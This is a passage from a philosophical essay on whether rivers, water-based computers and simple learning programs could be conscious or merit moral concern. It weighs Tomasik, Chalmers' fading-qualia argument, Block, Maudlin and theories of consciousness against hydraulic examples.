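With α at 0.1, go_left falls from 3 to 2.3, then to 1.67, 1.10 and 0.59. The program is punished four times before it goes right.

In his 2014 paper, Tomasik argues that programs like this deserve a very small amount of moral concern. To his view that sentience comes in degrees, he adds that reinforcement learning captures in simplified form something that animal brains do, and that this something is closely tied to an animal's welfare. The evidence for the similarity to brains is good. More elaborate programs learn from the gap between what they expected and what they got:

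δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the value the program had predicted for its situation, V(s′) is the value it predicts for the next one, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts the future. Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain follow the same pattern as δ.

But Tomasik also explains why δ is probably not pleasure. Once an animal has learned that a light means food, its dopamine spikes when the light comes on, not when it eats. We know from our own experience that most of the pleasure is in the eating. He concludes that pleasure would correspond to r instead. This weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. The impressive match between program and brain is in the learning signal, δ, but pleasure would have to be in r, which in the two-number learner is just a number that arrives from outside.

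The minus sign doesn't help either. Suppose we add 10 to every number in the example, so that the program starts with 13 and 11 and receives a reward of 6 each time it goes left. Its value for left then falls to 12.3, 11.67, 11.10 and 10.59, and it turns right after the fourth step, just as before. Every punishment has become a reward, yet the program behaves identically. Tomasik proves a general version for a program that lives for a fixed number of steps T and aims for the highest total:

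Σ(rₜ + c) = Tc + Σrₜ

The constant c adds the same amount whatever the program does, so it can't change which actions are best. He finds it absurd that the difference between happiness and suffering could depend on the sign. He suggests that a bad state might be one the agent tries to leave and avoid in future, but he admits that seeking one thing often amounts to avoiding another.

A river's past flow also affects its later flow. A river might split around an island into two channels, 1.2 metres and 1 metre deep, that both slope one metre per kilometre. The drag on the bed, ρghS, is about 11.8 newtons per square metre in the deeper channel and 9.8 in the shallower one. If the gravel starts to move at 11, only the deeper channel erodes, so it takes more of the water and erodes further. This superficially resembles a learner repeating what has worked.

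The comparison with an animal in pain shows where the likeness runs out.

| | Two-number learner | River | Animal in pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past events change what happens next | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Something evaluates the outcome | Yes, a number from outside | No | Yes, its own nervous system |
| A bad outcome leads to a change of course | Yes | No | Usually |
| Weighs escape against other needs | No | No | Often |
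| Protects the damaged part | No | No | Often |
| Seems to mind | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes |

The learner and the river match only in the top row of the table. The river deepens a channel because water is already flowing there, whether or not anything good comes of it. If a fallen tree blocks the deeper channel, the water backs up and spills into the other one. This happens even the first time, so it requires no record of earlier blockages.

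Tomasik makes only modest claims for his learners. He guesses that a fruit fly, with its 100,000 neurons, matters thousands of times more per learning update than a present-day program, though he says he made the number up. He thinks the programs on a graduate student's laptop might be comparable to one insect because computers learn so fast. He suggests adapting the rules for laboratory animals by replacing such programs where other methods will do, using fewer of them, and training them with rewards instead of punishments. His own point about the minus sign makes the last suggestion hard to carry out.

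The paper led Daniel Filan, Buck Shlegeris, Jan Leike, Mayank Daswani and others to found People for the Ethical Treatment of Reinforcement Learners, which was most active in 2014 and 2015. Its name plays on that of the animal rights group PETA.

A reader who discussed the two-number learner with Tomasik online thought he had compared it with the wrong kind of human learning. Pain makes us less likely to repeat an action, but so can habits and unconscious biases, which feel quite different. The reader said that unless the program has whatever circuits produce pain, its rewards are more like habits. Tomasik agreed that simple learners are more like the unconscious learning in our own bodies, but he thought such processes might still be marginally conscious "to themselves", though the parts of us that talk can't access them.

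His paper defends this with a political comparison. It argues that since we think it wrong to ignore poor and powerless people, we shouldn't ignore the parts of a brain that fail to win control of speech and memory. But ignoring powerless people is wrong because we already know they can suffer. We don't know this about the unheard parts of a brain, and the comparison was supposed to help us decide it.

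If anything, the river resembles habit more closely than the learner does. In 1890, William James quoted a French philosopher who compared habit to water, which hollows out a channel and follows it again when it next flows. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't show whether a river can feel pain.

### An algorithm named after rivers

*Applications of River Formation Dynamics* (Rabanal, Rodríguez and Rubio, 2017) reviews ten years of work on an algorithm that searches for short routes by imitating river erosion. By then, 54 researchers in nine countries had published work on its applications, which include robot navigation and the design of computer networks. Tomasik mentions the algorithm as one of his reasons for thinking that "dumb" physics solves problems of its own, though he grants that such algorithms often include operations that physics doesn't carry out.

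The programmer draws the problem as a set of points joined by lines and gives every point an altitude. The destination, which stands for the sea, gets altitude 0, and all the other points start at the same height. Simulated drops then set out from the starting point. A drop is more likely to take a steeper way down:

chance of a route = its slope ÷ the sum of all the downhill slopes

If one neighboring point is 2 units lower at a distance of 1, and another is 6 units lower at a distance of 2, the slopes are 2 and 3, so the drop takes the second with probability 0.6. Drops wear away the points they cross and leave sediment where the slope is gentle or where they get stuck. A short route to the sea falls by the same total height as a long one but over less distance, so it is steeper on average and more drops take it. Over many rounds, the drops tend to settle on a good route.

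Several parts of this have no counterpart in a river:

- The programmer chooses the destination because somebody wants to get there. A real river may end in the ocean or in a salt lake in the desert, and neither counts as a failure.
- In one version, a drop that has reached the sea gets a score for its whole route, and the score determines how much it erodes every point along the way. In a river, a pebble moves or stays put according to the water pushing on it at that moment.
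- Drops sometimes climb uphill, so that they can discover routes they would otherwise miss. The program makes this rarer as it goes on, and then more common again from time to time.
- The program stops when all the drops follow the same route, or when it meets some other condition. A river has no point at which it has finished.

Rabanal and his co-authors describe the sediment in a dead end as a punishment for drops that went there. Something similar happens in a river, where silt gradually fills a backwater. But a river lacks the parts that turn flowing downhill into a search for the best route. We could add those parts, perhaps with pumps and a computer, and have a route planner made of water. It would still need G, and finding short routes isn't a plausible candidate for G.

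### Adding pain to a game character

Muehlhauser has tried to find the point at which added features would make him care. He used MESH: Hero, an old puzzle game for which he had once written some extra objects. The player guides a character called the Hero past fires, bombs and worms to an exit. If a bomb goes off nearby and the Hero has no shield, the program removes the Hero and puts a gravestone in its place. Muehlhauser is confident that nothing bad has happened to anyone at that point. He then imagines six additions:

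1. The Hero plans its own route to the exit.
2. It can see only what is in its line of sight, so it has to explore.
3. It moves smoothly, and checks a thin outer "skin" for collisions every millisecond.
4. One in every hundred points on the skin detects damage, and a hit there makes the Hero move away.
5. It has a health score that starts at 1,000 and loses one point for each hit on the skin and five for each hit further in.
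6. The detectors send signals to a "brain", which then triggers the withdrawal.

At each stage, Muehlhauser asks whether the Hero is now a moral patient, and he always answers no. By the sixth stage, the Hero could seem to meet several of the criteria that the biologist Victoria Braithwaite used in 2010 to argue that fish are conscious. It detects damage, sends the signals to a brain and keeps a simple record of its own condition. Muehlhauser guesses that Braithwaite wouldn't think the Hero conscious either. If he's right, she must mean more by words such as "nociception" and "self-model" than they appear to mean, and he wants someone to write down the program that would meet her criteria as she means them.

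Tomasik instead compares cases like this to Campbell's law, the observation that people will find ways to game any simple measure once something depends on it. He proposes using many measures of consciousness at once and avoiding systems designed specifically to pass them. Under this approach, a robot that passed only some of the measures would count as less conscious, but not as unconscious.

Tomasik could exploit a weakness in this exercise. Muehlhauser is a functionalist, so he believes that some program would be conscious. If he made each step small enough and answered no every time, he would eventually be wrong, just as someone who adds grains of sand one at a time and always denies that they form a heap will eventually be wrong. His six answers of no are good evidence of how he thinks about the Hero, but they can't show where moral concern should begin.

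Muehlhauser starts to worry about a program when it captures the details of his experience so well that he can imagine that being the program feels like being him, or when it becomes too complicated for him to follow. Turbulent water is also too complicated to follow, but he says that complexity alone doesn't worry him. The system would also have to do something highly sophisticated that matches conscious human behavior.

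The river has none of the six additions. Someone who cares about the river because it computes would have to explain why the Hero, which has a health score and damage detectors, doesn't deserve at least as much concern.

### Who has to show what

A town that leaves a boulder in a river for the sake of the water gives something up, and its residents can reasonably ask why. Pointing out that the water resembles a mind doesn't answer them, because some resemblance can always be found. The same kind of argument would support leaving the boulder for its own sake, or moving it because the water would prefer more room. So whoever asks for the sacrifice has to say what property would make the water matter morally and give some reason to think the water has it.

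One objection to requiring a demonstrated resemblance to minds is that people have used similar demands to exclude others before. Until the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because many doctors doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. Figdor, in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, argues that science doesn't justify treating the human case as the standard for what counts as mental. Tomasik similarly points out that toddlers, most animals and adults with severe verbal impairments matter even though they can't tell us how they feel.

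The reply is right that a moral patient might lack human-like signs such as a face, a voice or a familiar kind of brain, and anyone who insists on them needs to argue for that requirement. But when the doctors changed their minds about babies, they had evidence from the babies themselves that bore on whether operations hurt them, and didn't simply decide that any resemblance would do. In 1987, for example, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that adding a strong painkiller during surgery on premature babies reduced their hormonal stress response and their complications afterwards.

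Requiring G is also different from requiring that something be human. The bumblebees that weighed heat against sugar did rather well, though they have no voice and very little that we would recognize as a face. A sceptic therefore has to define G in a way that leaves open whether creatures so unlike us have it. Defining G as having human neurons would exclude the bees, and any intelligent visitors from another planet, before we had looked at anything they do.

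Figdor can fairly demand that her critics explain why "prefer" isn't literal when biologists use it. But anyone who infers a moral duty from the literal use of the word needs a further argument, because something could literally have a preference without being harmed when that preference is frustrated.

Suppose a defender of the river accepts this burden and follows Carruthers in taking G to be thwarted desire. The defender would then need to find something in the water that a dam frustrates and that keeps working against the dam. The water's rise behind the dam until it spills over the top is not enough, because water in a bath with the plug in and the tap running does the same.

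## Whether the algorithm or the matter counts

A human headache is an easier place to start than a dammed river. It plainly deserves concern, and while it lasts the person's brain is doing something. If the brain is running an algorithm, and running it is what makes the headache hurt, then water that ran the same algorithm would deserve the same concern. Written out, the argument is:

1. The brain activity in this headache deserves concern because it hurts.
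2. Anything organized in the same way, down to a stated level of detail, hurts in the same way, whatever it is made of.
3. This water is organized in that way, down to that level, and is in the matching state now.
4. So this water deserves the same concern.

We have found nothing in a natural current that satisfies premise 3. If premise 2 is false, even finding the right algorithm in a river wouldn't be enough to show that the river matters morally.

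Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends premise 2. He describes both computations and the organization of systems by how their parts affect one another, and any brain fits many such descriptions. At a coarse level, a brain consists of two hemispheres that affect each other. Two tanks of water joined by a pipe also affect each other, but nobody thinks the tanks feel pain. Chalmers therefore requires a level of description fine enough to determine everything the person is disposed to do, and he thinks single neurons are probably fine enough. He also requires the systems being compared to be in matching states, because a sleeping twin doesn't share our waking experiences.

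### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The main support for premise 2 is a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace someone's brain. It goes like this:

1. Suppose premise 2 is false. Then there could be a system of silicon chips, called Robot, that is organized exactly like a conscious person but feels nothing.
2. Surgeons replace one of the person's neurons with a chip that takes in the same signals and sends out the same signals.
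3. They replace its neighbours, and go on until only chips are left. The organization stays the same throughout, so the person's behavior does too.
4. The person was conscious at the start and Robot isn't, so along the way experience must either stop all at once or fade.
5. If it stopped all at once, a single neuron would make the difference between a full field of experience and nothing. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely, because no known law of nature has a jump like that.
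6. If it faded, someone in the middle of the series would be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers thinks this very unlikely too.
7. So premise 2 is probably true.

Chalmers illustrates step 6 with a man called Joe, who is halfway through the series and watching a basketball game. Where the original person sees bright red and yellow uniforms and has a throbbing headache, Joe sees a washed-out pink and feels only the slightest twinge. But because he is organized like the original person, he says that the uniforms are dazzling and that he has a terrible headache. He also believes it, if belief is a matter of how the brain works.

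Silicon isn't essential to the argument. Chalmers replaces the neurons with tiny people, and then has one person do all their jobs by keeping written records. It seems we could also use small hydraulic valves. If the argument works for chips, it should also work for water organized like a brain.

### Whether Joe could be wrong

The weakest premise is in step 6, which says that a rational, attentive person can't be so wrong about what he feels. Chalmers considers a possible counterexample, people with blindness denial, who can't see but insist that they can. He answers that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's.

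That answer assumes that a system is healthy if it is organized like a healthy person. Block objects that this begs the question (reported in Mogensen 2025, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*). If feeling depends partly on neurons, then Joe's ability to tell what he feels has broken down, even though his chips work as Chalmers stipulates. Our evidence that people are usually right about their headaches also comes entirely from people whose brains are made of neurons. It is reasonable to extend that generalization to Joe, but someone who denies premise 2 would expect it to fail in his case.

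Asking Joe wouldn't help. Chalmers has a second version, in which a switch moves control back and forth between part of someone's brain and a silicon copy of that part. If the copy produced a different color experience, red and blue would alternate before the person's eyes without the person noticing. He says that we know the result in advance, because the person will report that nothing changed, and that this would be hard to dispute as evidence. But the person would say so in either case:

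P(reports no change | experience stays the same) = P(reports no change | experience changes) = 1

A report that is equally likely on both hypotheses isn't evidence for either. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, adds that it isn't absurd for introspection to miss a real change if the front of the brain is in exactly the same condition as before. Chalmers once thought the switching version was more powerful, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the gradual one.

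Mogensen offers a reply that doesn't require Joe to be wrong about his experience. Suppose someone replaces the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze, but it never becomes a bronze of Plato. Likewise, if an experience is a pattern of activity in brain tissue, then halfway through the series it may be indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but definite that he has no other. In that case, he never has a faint headache that he mistakes for a throbbing one.

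This needs an assumption about how experience fits together. If the surgeons began with all the neurons that handle vision, we might expect Joe to lose his sight while keeping his headache, and he would then be wrong about his sight. To rule that out, Mogensen supposes that the parts of an experience exist only as parts of one pattern across the brain. He acknowledges that this assumption and the claim that consciousness is vague are controversial, but both are reasonable enough to show that step 6 isn't the only alternative to a sudden stop.

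Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, objects to the set-up because he doubts that a physically different part could do exactly what a neuron does. It might respond a millisecond late, for example. Such differences add up as more neurons are replaced, so experience could change too, first a little and then a lot. Chalmers replies that neurons are noisy, so a chip only has to stay within the range of what the neuron might have done anyway. But neurons also change as they work, and Godfrey-Smith thinks this makes small differences compound.

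A brain made of water pipes would be very slow. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. If each one took a cubic centimetre of plumbing, the whole would fill a cube about 460 metres on a side. Water moving at a metre per second would take nearly eight minutes to cross it, while a signal can cross a human brain in about a twentieth of a second. The water brain would run about ten thousand times more slowly than a human one, and an hour's headache would last more than a year. It couldn't keep a human body upright, so it wouldn't have a person's dispositions unless its body and surroundings were slowed to match. But nobody has a good argument that such a slow process couldn't involve pain.

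### A nation of people with radios

Many people feel sure that no arrangement of pipes could be in pain. The best-known appeal to this intuition is from 1978, when Block asked readers to imagine the population of China controlling a human body by radio. Each citizen follows a simple instruction, such as to send a particular signal if a certain symbol appears on a satellite display and certain signals arrive from the body. Together, the citizens go through the same functional states as a brain. Yet it seems absurd that the nation itself might feel pain, in addition to any pain its citizens feel.

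Block used the case to set out a dilemma. He called a version of functionalism liberal if it attributes minds to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them. Which mistake a version makes depends largely on how it describes inputs and outputs. If pain must begin with impulses in human nerves, the theory is chauvinist, because an intelligent visitor from another planet couldn't be in pain. If any input will do, the theory is liberal, because someone rich enough to manipulate the economy of Bolivia might give it the organization of a person in pain, and the economy would then count as being in pain. The first description excludes a river too easily, because it has no nerves, while the second makes a river too easy to include, because it has plenty of inputs.

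The dilemma works only if we already know which things have minds. We know that we do, but the claim that the nation of China lacks one rests only on the feeling that it would be absurd for it to have one. Chalmers answers that it seems equally absurd for 10¹¹ neurons to produce a headache, even though they do.

Barnett (2008), in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, proposes a source for the feeling. He asks us to consider Descartes and Hobbes as a pair. Each was conscious, but it seems absurd that the pair might have had an experience of its own. It still seems absurd if we add more people, or use carrots or neurons instead. Barnett concludes that we intuitively think of a conscious being as something with no parts. He thinks this explains our reactions to the nation-of-China example and to Hilary Putnam's similar example of a swarm of bees organized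 like a person.

Barnett argues that if we have good reason to think that a brain, with all its parts, is conscious, we should stop trusting a feeling that counts against anything with parts. He doesn't claim that conscious beings really have no parts. Most scientists think we do have good reason to consider brains conscious, so for them the apparent absurdity of conscious pipes is very weak evidence.

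The same diagnosis suggests that we are biased in favor of rivers. Barnett notes that we find it easier to think of a human body as conscious because it looks like one solid thing. A river also looks like one continuous thing, while a water computer is visibly a mass of pipes. So the river may seem more likely to have a mind, even if the pipes are organized far more like a brain.

### A river that runs a program

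One writer has argued online that if the right program is enough for consciousness, someone could build a conscious river. The argument starts with a program we assume would be conscious on an ordinary computer, and limits it to some very large number of steps. We can then rewrite the program so that it never uses the same instruction twice, by copying out each loop as many times as it might run and writing a separate continuation for every choice. We can also give each new result its own place in memory. Nothing then has to return to an earlier part of the program, so we can lay it out down a mountainside as pipes and switches, with water running only downhill. People ask it questions by filling certain pipes at the edge and read its answers from others.

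The writer then changes how the river runs. Gates can divide it into sections, each with its own water, so that no drop travels the whole way. Several waves can run down the mountain at once, which would presumably be several minds in the same pipes. A section can also be replaced with a device that releases the same amount of water that the section was recorded releasing. If the water above and below the device flows as before, does the experience have a gap? The writer concludes that either programs aren't enough for consciousness, or consciousness is an illusion, or our ordinary ideas about it are wrong.

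A functionalist can easily accept most of this. Our own bodies replace their atoms, and several waves are several runs of the program. The recording device repeats an old output regardless of its input, so it no longer implements that part of the program, and there is no reason to expect experience there.

The functionalist's best reply is that the rewritten river gives the right answers but isn't organized like a brain at the level of parts and their effects on one another. In a brain, the same neurons fire repeatedly and affect one another in loops. In the river, each switch operates at most once, and most of the switches belong to continuations that never happen. This makes the river closer to Block's machine that looks up its side of a conversation. Premise 2 doesn't apply to the river, so a functionalist like Chalmers can deny that it is conscious and still say that a water brain with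 loops would be.

It would also be impossibly large. A program with 100 successive two-way choices has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible endings. If each ending needed one litre of plumbing, the plumbing would take up more than a million times the volume of the Earth.

### The armature and the idle machines

The philosopher Tim Maudlin found a way to use water troughs against computational theories that doesn't rely on water seeming an unlikely material. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, gives no weight to the feeling that pipes can't have toothaches, since he finds it just as hard to see how nerve impulses could produce them. He argues instead that three claims can't all be true:

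- Running a certain program on certain data is enough for a toothache.
- A system that isn't computing anything beyond the trivial can't have a toothache.
- What a system feels at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

Maudlin begins with a machine called Klara that runs the toothache program. Klara keeps its data in a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. We record the order in which Klara visits the troughs and what it does to each, then rearrange the troughs in that order. If Klara returns to a trough, we add a second one at the position of the later visit and connect the two with a pipe so that they always hold the same value.

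A much simpler machine can now make every change Klara made. It is an arm that travels along the row once, filling some troughs from a hose and knocking the drain plugs out of others. But the arm would do the same whatever the troughs held, so it performs at most a trivial computation, and by the second claim it has no toothache.

To restore what is missing, Maudlin puts a float in each trough and chains it to a spare copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy still at the matching step. If a trough held the wrong value, its float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and that copy would take over from the arm. Maudlin calls this arrangement Olympia. Olympia would respond correctly to any data, so it is running the program, and the first claim therefore implies that it has a toothache.

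On the original data, however, no float moves. The arm travels along the row exactly as it did before, and the spare copies stand idle. The third claim then implies that Olympia feels nothing, because the arm alone feels nothing. The conflict is sharper if the chains rust until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. Olympia then no longer runs the program, so the toothache should stop, even though the arm still moves exactly as before.

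Maudlin keeps the third claim and rejects the first. A functionalist could instead reject the third and say that what a system feels depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. This is the counterfactual condition again, and the example of the rusty chains shows how odd it can be. Maudlin also considers the idea that different chains make for different physical activity even when nothing pulls them. He replies that if we remove a pin from a pinball machine, and the ball never comes near that pin, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons.

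A better reply gives up the claim about programs but keeps the one about organization. We count Olympia as being in a given state if *either* the arm is over a particular trough *or* some copy of Klara is in that state. Meeting that definition is enough to run a program in Maudlin's sense, but the parts that would affect one another in Klara don't affect one another in Olympia. A functionalist can therefore say that Klara has the toothache and Olympia doesn't, with or without rust. Maudlin is sympathetic to this reply. He thinks the causal structure that actually produces the behavior is what matters, and he leaves open whether a hydraulic brain, with pulses of water in place of nerve impulses, would be conscious.

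The reply leaves part of the puzzle in place. Maudlin imagines cutting a brain connection that wasn't going to carry a signal during the next few minutes. This changes the brain's organization slightly, but surely the headache goes on. Chalmers can agree, because under premise 2 the same organization is enough for the same experience, but a change in organization need not change the experience. But cutting all the idle connections would leave something much like Bishop's stripped robot, and Chalmers does want to say that the robot has lost something.

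### Slicing a water computer

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy devised another test, the slicing problem, which asks how many minds a water computer would have. In their computer, a stream in a pipe stands for 1 and a dry pipe for 0. Two jets that meet in mid-air fall into a cup between them, while a single jet shoots past it. If the cup leads to the output pipe, the gate computes "and". If the cup leads to a drain and the output catches the jets that shoot past, the gate computes "exclusive or". Together they give

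NAND(a, b) = XOR(1, AND(a, b))

which is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. With enough NAND gates, we can build any circuit an ordinary computer uses.

Each gate works the same way through its whole thickness. So we can slide a thin sheet down the middle of every pipe and gate, parallel to the flow, and get two computers that run the same program side by side. If we put food coloring in one, the other stays clear. When we pull the sheet out, we have one computer again.

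Suppose the program produces a headache. If every separate run counts, the sheet turns one headache into two without adding any water, and nine sheets would make ten headaches. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think many people will find it hard to believe that minds can multiply so easily.

We could instead count one headache while the two halves do exactly the same thing, but then we need to say what happens when they start to differ. If the slightest difference creates a second headache, minds multiply even more easily than before. The same view has a strange moral result. If three people had slightly different headaches, we could reduce the number of headaches by making all three exactly alike, even if that made one person's worse. "The Slicing Problem" favors theories that tie consciousness to physical fields, because slicing a field would leave less energy on each side.

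The functionalist's best reply is to accept that there are two headaches. Two people with identical headaches count as two people in pain because they are separate, and the size of their heads makes no difference. This seems right when the halves are fully separate, but if the sheet between them had holes, they would affect each other a little, and it is hard to say how many headaches there would be.

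This problem can arise in a natural river, because a gravel bar can slice the current in two. In the earlier example of a river smoothing its inflow, a jump from 10 to 20 cubic metres a second raised the outflow to 12 after an hour. If a gravel bar splits the flow equally between two channels that respond at the same rate, each receives 10 and lets out 6, so the total is still 12. Each channel now runs the smoothing algorithm that the whole river ran before. Anyone who thinks that each run deserves a little concern for its own sake has to say whether the gravel bar has doubled the amount of concern owed.

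### Percy's three-way conflict

Someone who wants to attribute minds on the basis of algorithms also has to say which algorithm a system is running. We can build a piece of plumbing with two input pipes, a and b, and two output pipes, one of which gives "exclusive or" and the other "and". If we watch only one of the outputs, the plumbing computes that function alone. If we read the two together as a binary number, it adds:

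| a | b | "And" output | "Exclusive or" output | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, uses this circuit to show that the algorithm depends on which inputs and outputs we pick out. It also depends on where we say the system ends and what we take its states to mean. He argues that defenders of computational theories of consciousness must therefore weaken at least one of three attractive claims: that the algorithm makes a causal difference, that any suitable material can run it, and that only a modest number of things are conscious.

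If we say the plumbing runs every algorithm we can find in it, the third claim becomes hard to defend, because most things will run a great many algorithms. If we allow only certain materials, we give up the second claim. We could let an observer decide which algorithm counts, but then whether someone has a headache would depend on the observer, which Percy rightly finds hard to accept.

A natural answer is to take the whole mechanism, with all its outputs, so that the plumbing is simply an adder. This deals with part of the problem, but then it matters more where the mechanism ends, since whatever the output pipes lead to could be part of a larger system. Percy doesn't think any general principle settles the matter. He suggests that the algorithms behind consciousness might be so intricate that very few things run them. A heap of sand, for example, can take an enormous number of shapes,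 but each grain falls only once, so the heap can't carry out long chains of operations. If he is right, the most promising way to save computational theories would also exclude ordinary rivers.

### Brain waves and living tissue

If premise 2 is false, something about the matter itself may count. Godfrey-Smith thinks nervous systems are special because they combine signals between particular neurons with slower, more diffuse rhythms of electrical activity across the whole brain, which an electrode on the scalp can pick up. He conjectures that experience depends on this combination. He thinks a brain-wide rhythm would help explain why an experience includes sights, sounds, mood and the feel of the body all at once, since all of these can disturb the rhythm.

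Some of his evidence comes from flies. In one experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed flies two objects that flickered at different rates. The flies usually attended to the larger one, and the rhythm of its flicker showed up in their brain activity. The experimenters then switched on a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller object more attractive. The flies attended to it more, and a faster rhythm that the brain itself produced, at 20 to 30 cycles per second, synchronized with its flicker.

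This is good evidence that the rhythm is involved in attention in flies, but much weaker evidence that it has to be electrical, since no one has tried replacing it with anything else. Block has also asked Godfrey-Smith why flickering electric lights have no obvious effect on what we feel if these rhythms matter so much. Godfrey-Smith calls it a good question but doesn't answer it.

Godfrey-Smith requires large-scale activity, a network of connections, and senses and actions that give the animal a point of view. Waves in a lake seem to have the first of these, since they spread out, overlap and respond to disturbances from every side, but a lake is further from an animal than the plants he excludes. He doesn't insist that a conscious system be alive, and someone might build one from other materials. It would need real large-scale activity of this kind, though, and a program that only calculated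 the activity wouldn't be enough.

In work published in 2025, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is probably tied to how living things keep themselves alive, from the chemistry of single cells to the brain's regulation of the body. If so, even a perfect copy of the brain's signals in water pipes would lack something important, because nothing in the pipes has to keep itself alive. Seth's view would explain why the conscious things we know of are all living animals. But these animals also share nervous systems and complicated behavior, so we can't tell from this pattern which of the three matters.

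Experiments on people have a similar limit. A researcher can flash a word on a screen so briefly that people report seeing it on some trials and not on others, and then compare what their brains did. When people report seeing the word, activity typically spreads through distant parts of the brain and stays linked. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene describes this as an assembly on the scale of the whole brain, and he expects that a machine with the same architecture could be conscious. Mogensen uses the same finding to describe a view on which only brain tissue would do. The experiments can't decide between them, because they compare different activity in the same material:

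| | In neurons | In water |
|---|---|---|
| Activity spreads and stays linked | People report seeing the word | No evidence |
| Activity stays local | People usually report seeing nothing | No evidence |

Such studies can show which functions go with experience in humans. To learn whether those functions would be enough for experience in water, we would need evidence for the right-hand column. A water brain's reports wouldn't provide it, for the same reason that Joe's don't. Studying animals such as flies and octopuses helps a little, because their neurons are arranged very differently from ours, but their brains are still made of neurons.

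## What theories of consciousness say about very simple systems

Neuroscientists have used experiments like these to build theories of consciousness, and several of the theories state conditions precise enough that we can check whether a river meets them. Some of the conditions are so easy to meet that a pair of neurons can satisfy them. We then have to decide whether to believe that the pair is conscious or to doubt the theory.

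### Four conditions and three simple systems

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory is mainly about vision. When we look at something, signals first sweep forward through the brain's visual areas, which is enough to pick out basic features. Lamme argues that we see the thing consciously only when later areas send signals back to earlier ones, so that the brain can separate objects from their background and assemble an organized scene. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) describes the evidence that the forward sweep isn't enough for conscious vision, including masking experiments, in which a second image quickly follows the first, and studies using magnetic stimulation of the brain.

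Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in 1988, holds that the brain has many specialized systems that can work in parallel and share a workspace with very little capacity. Representations compete to enter the workspace, which broadcasts the winner to every system for use in reasoning, memory and action. A state is conscious, according to the theory, when it is in the workspace. In the version that Dehaene and others developed, entry is abrupt, and activity "ignites" across the brain about 250 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. Tomasik argued that broadcasting has no natural threshold. Ignition is evidence against his claim in human brains, though someone could presumably build a workspace that filled gradually.

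According to higher-order theories, a conscious system must represent its own mental states. In the versions Butlin and colleagues use, the system monitors its perceptions, distinguishes reliable ones from noise, and tends to believe the ones it judges reliable.

In Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts physically affect one another in ways that any division of the system would disrupt, whatever tasks it performs. The amount of this integration is called Φ. Tononi and Koch (2014) conclude in *Consciousness* that some very simple systems have a little consciousness, but that heaps of sand, groups of people and networks whose signals travel only one way have none.

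For the small network in the table, we can take two neurons that each copy the other's last state.

| Theory and condition | River current | Thermostat | Two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing: later stages of perception send signals back to earlier ones | Only in a loose sense, since disturbances can travel upstream but the water perceives nothing | Only if we count the room, because the heater warms the air around the sensor | Yes, if any loop will do. No, if the loop must produce an organized scene |
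| Global workspace: specialized systems compete for a small shared space whose contents reach them all | No, it has no specialized systems and no bottleneck | No, it has one sensor and one switch | No, nothing competes |
| Higher-order: the system monitors its own perceptions for reliability | No, it has no perceptions to monitor | No, it acts on a false reading as readily as on a true one | No, neither neuron checks the other |
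| Integrated information: no division of the system preserves what the parts do to one another | Unknown. Nearby regions of water affect one another, but nobody seems to have calculated Φ | A little, according to Tononi, though a strictly one-way device would get none | Yes, 2 bits by the formula below |

A river is recurrent in the loose sense that events downstream can affect the water upstream, as long as waves travel faster than the current. Long waves in shallow water move at √(gh), where g is gravitational acceleration and h is the depth. In a river two metres deep, this is about 4.4 metres per second, so if the current flows at 1.5 metres per second, a disturbance can travel upstream at 2.9. Where the same water slides over a weir in a sheet ten centimetres deep, waves move at only about one metre per second. If the sheet flows faster than that, disturbances can't travel back upstream.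 A theory that counted any loop as conscious would then imply that the river is conscious above the weir but not on it.

A theory that requires only recurrence for consciousness doesn't exclude weirs, though Lamme didn't have them in mind. Theorists have to say what else consciousness requires.

### Networks of two, three, seven and nine neurons

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, turn this difficulty into a general challenge. For each computational model of consciousness, they claim, we can describe a tiny network that satisfies the model and that nobody would want to call conscious. Their examples are:

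- two neurons connected to each other, which make a recurrent system
- three interconnected neurons that fire in synchrony, for theories based on brain rhythms
- seven neurons for a model in which neurons compete and the winner settles into a stable exchange with its inputs: three competitors, three inputs and one neuron that controls vigilance
- nine neurons, in three clusters of three, for a measure of complexity that Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998

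They also describe a thermostat as two neurons, a sensor connected to a switch. Together with the heater, these would satisfy a theory that bases consciousness on the loop between perceiving and acting.

The nine-neuron network is the surprising one, because the measure of complexity requires a rich range of internal states. Herzog and colleagues give each neuron p bits, and so 2ᵖ possible states. The three neurons in a cluster settle the value of each bit by majority vote. They take 100 milliseconds over the first bit, 50 over the second, and half as long each time after that. The total is

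100 + 50 + ... + 200/2ᵖ = 200(1 − 1/2ᵖ)

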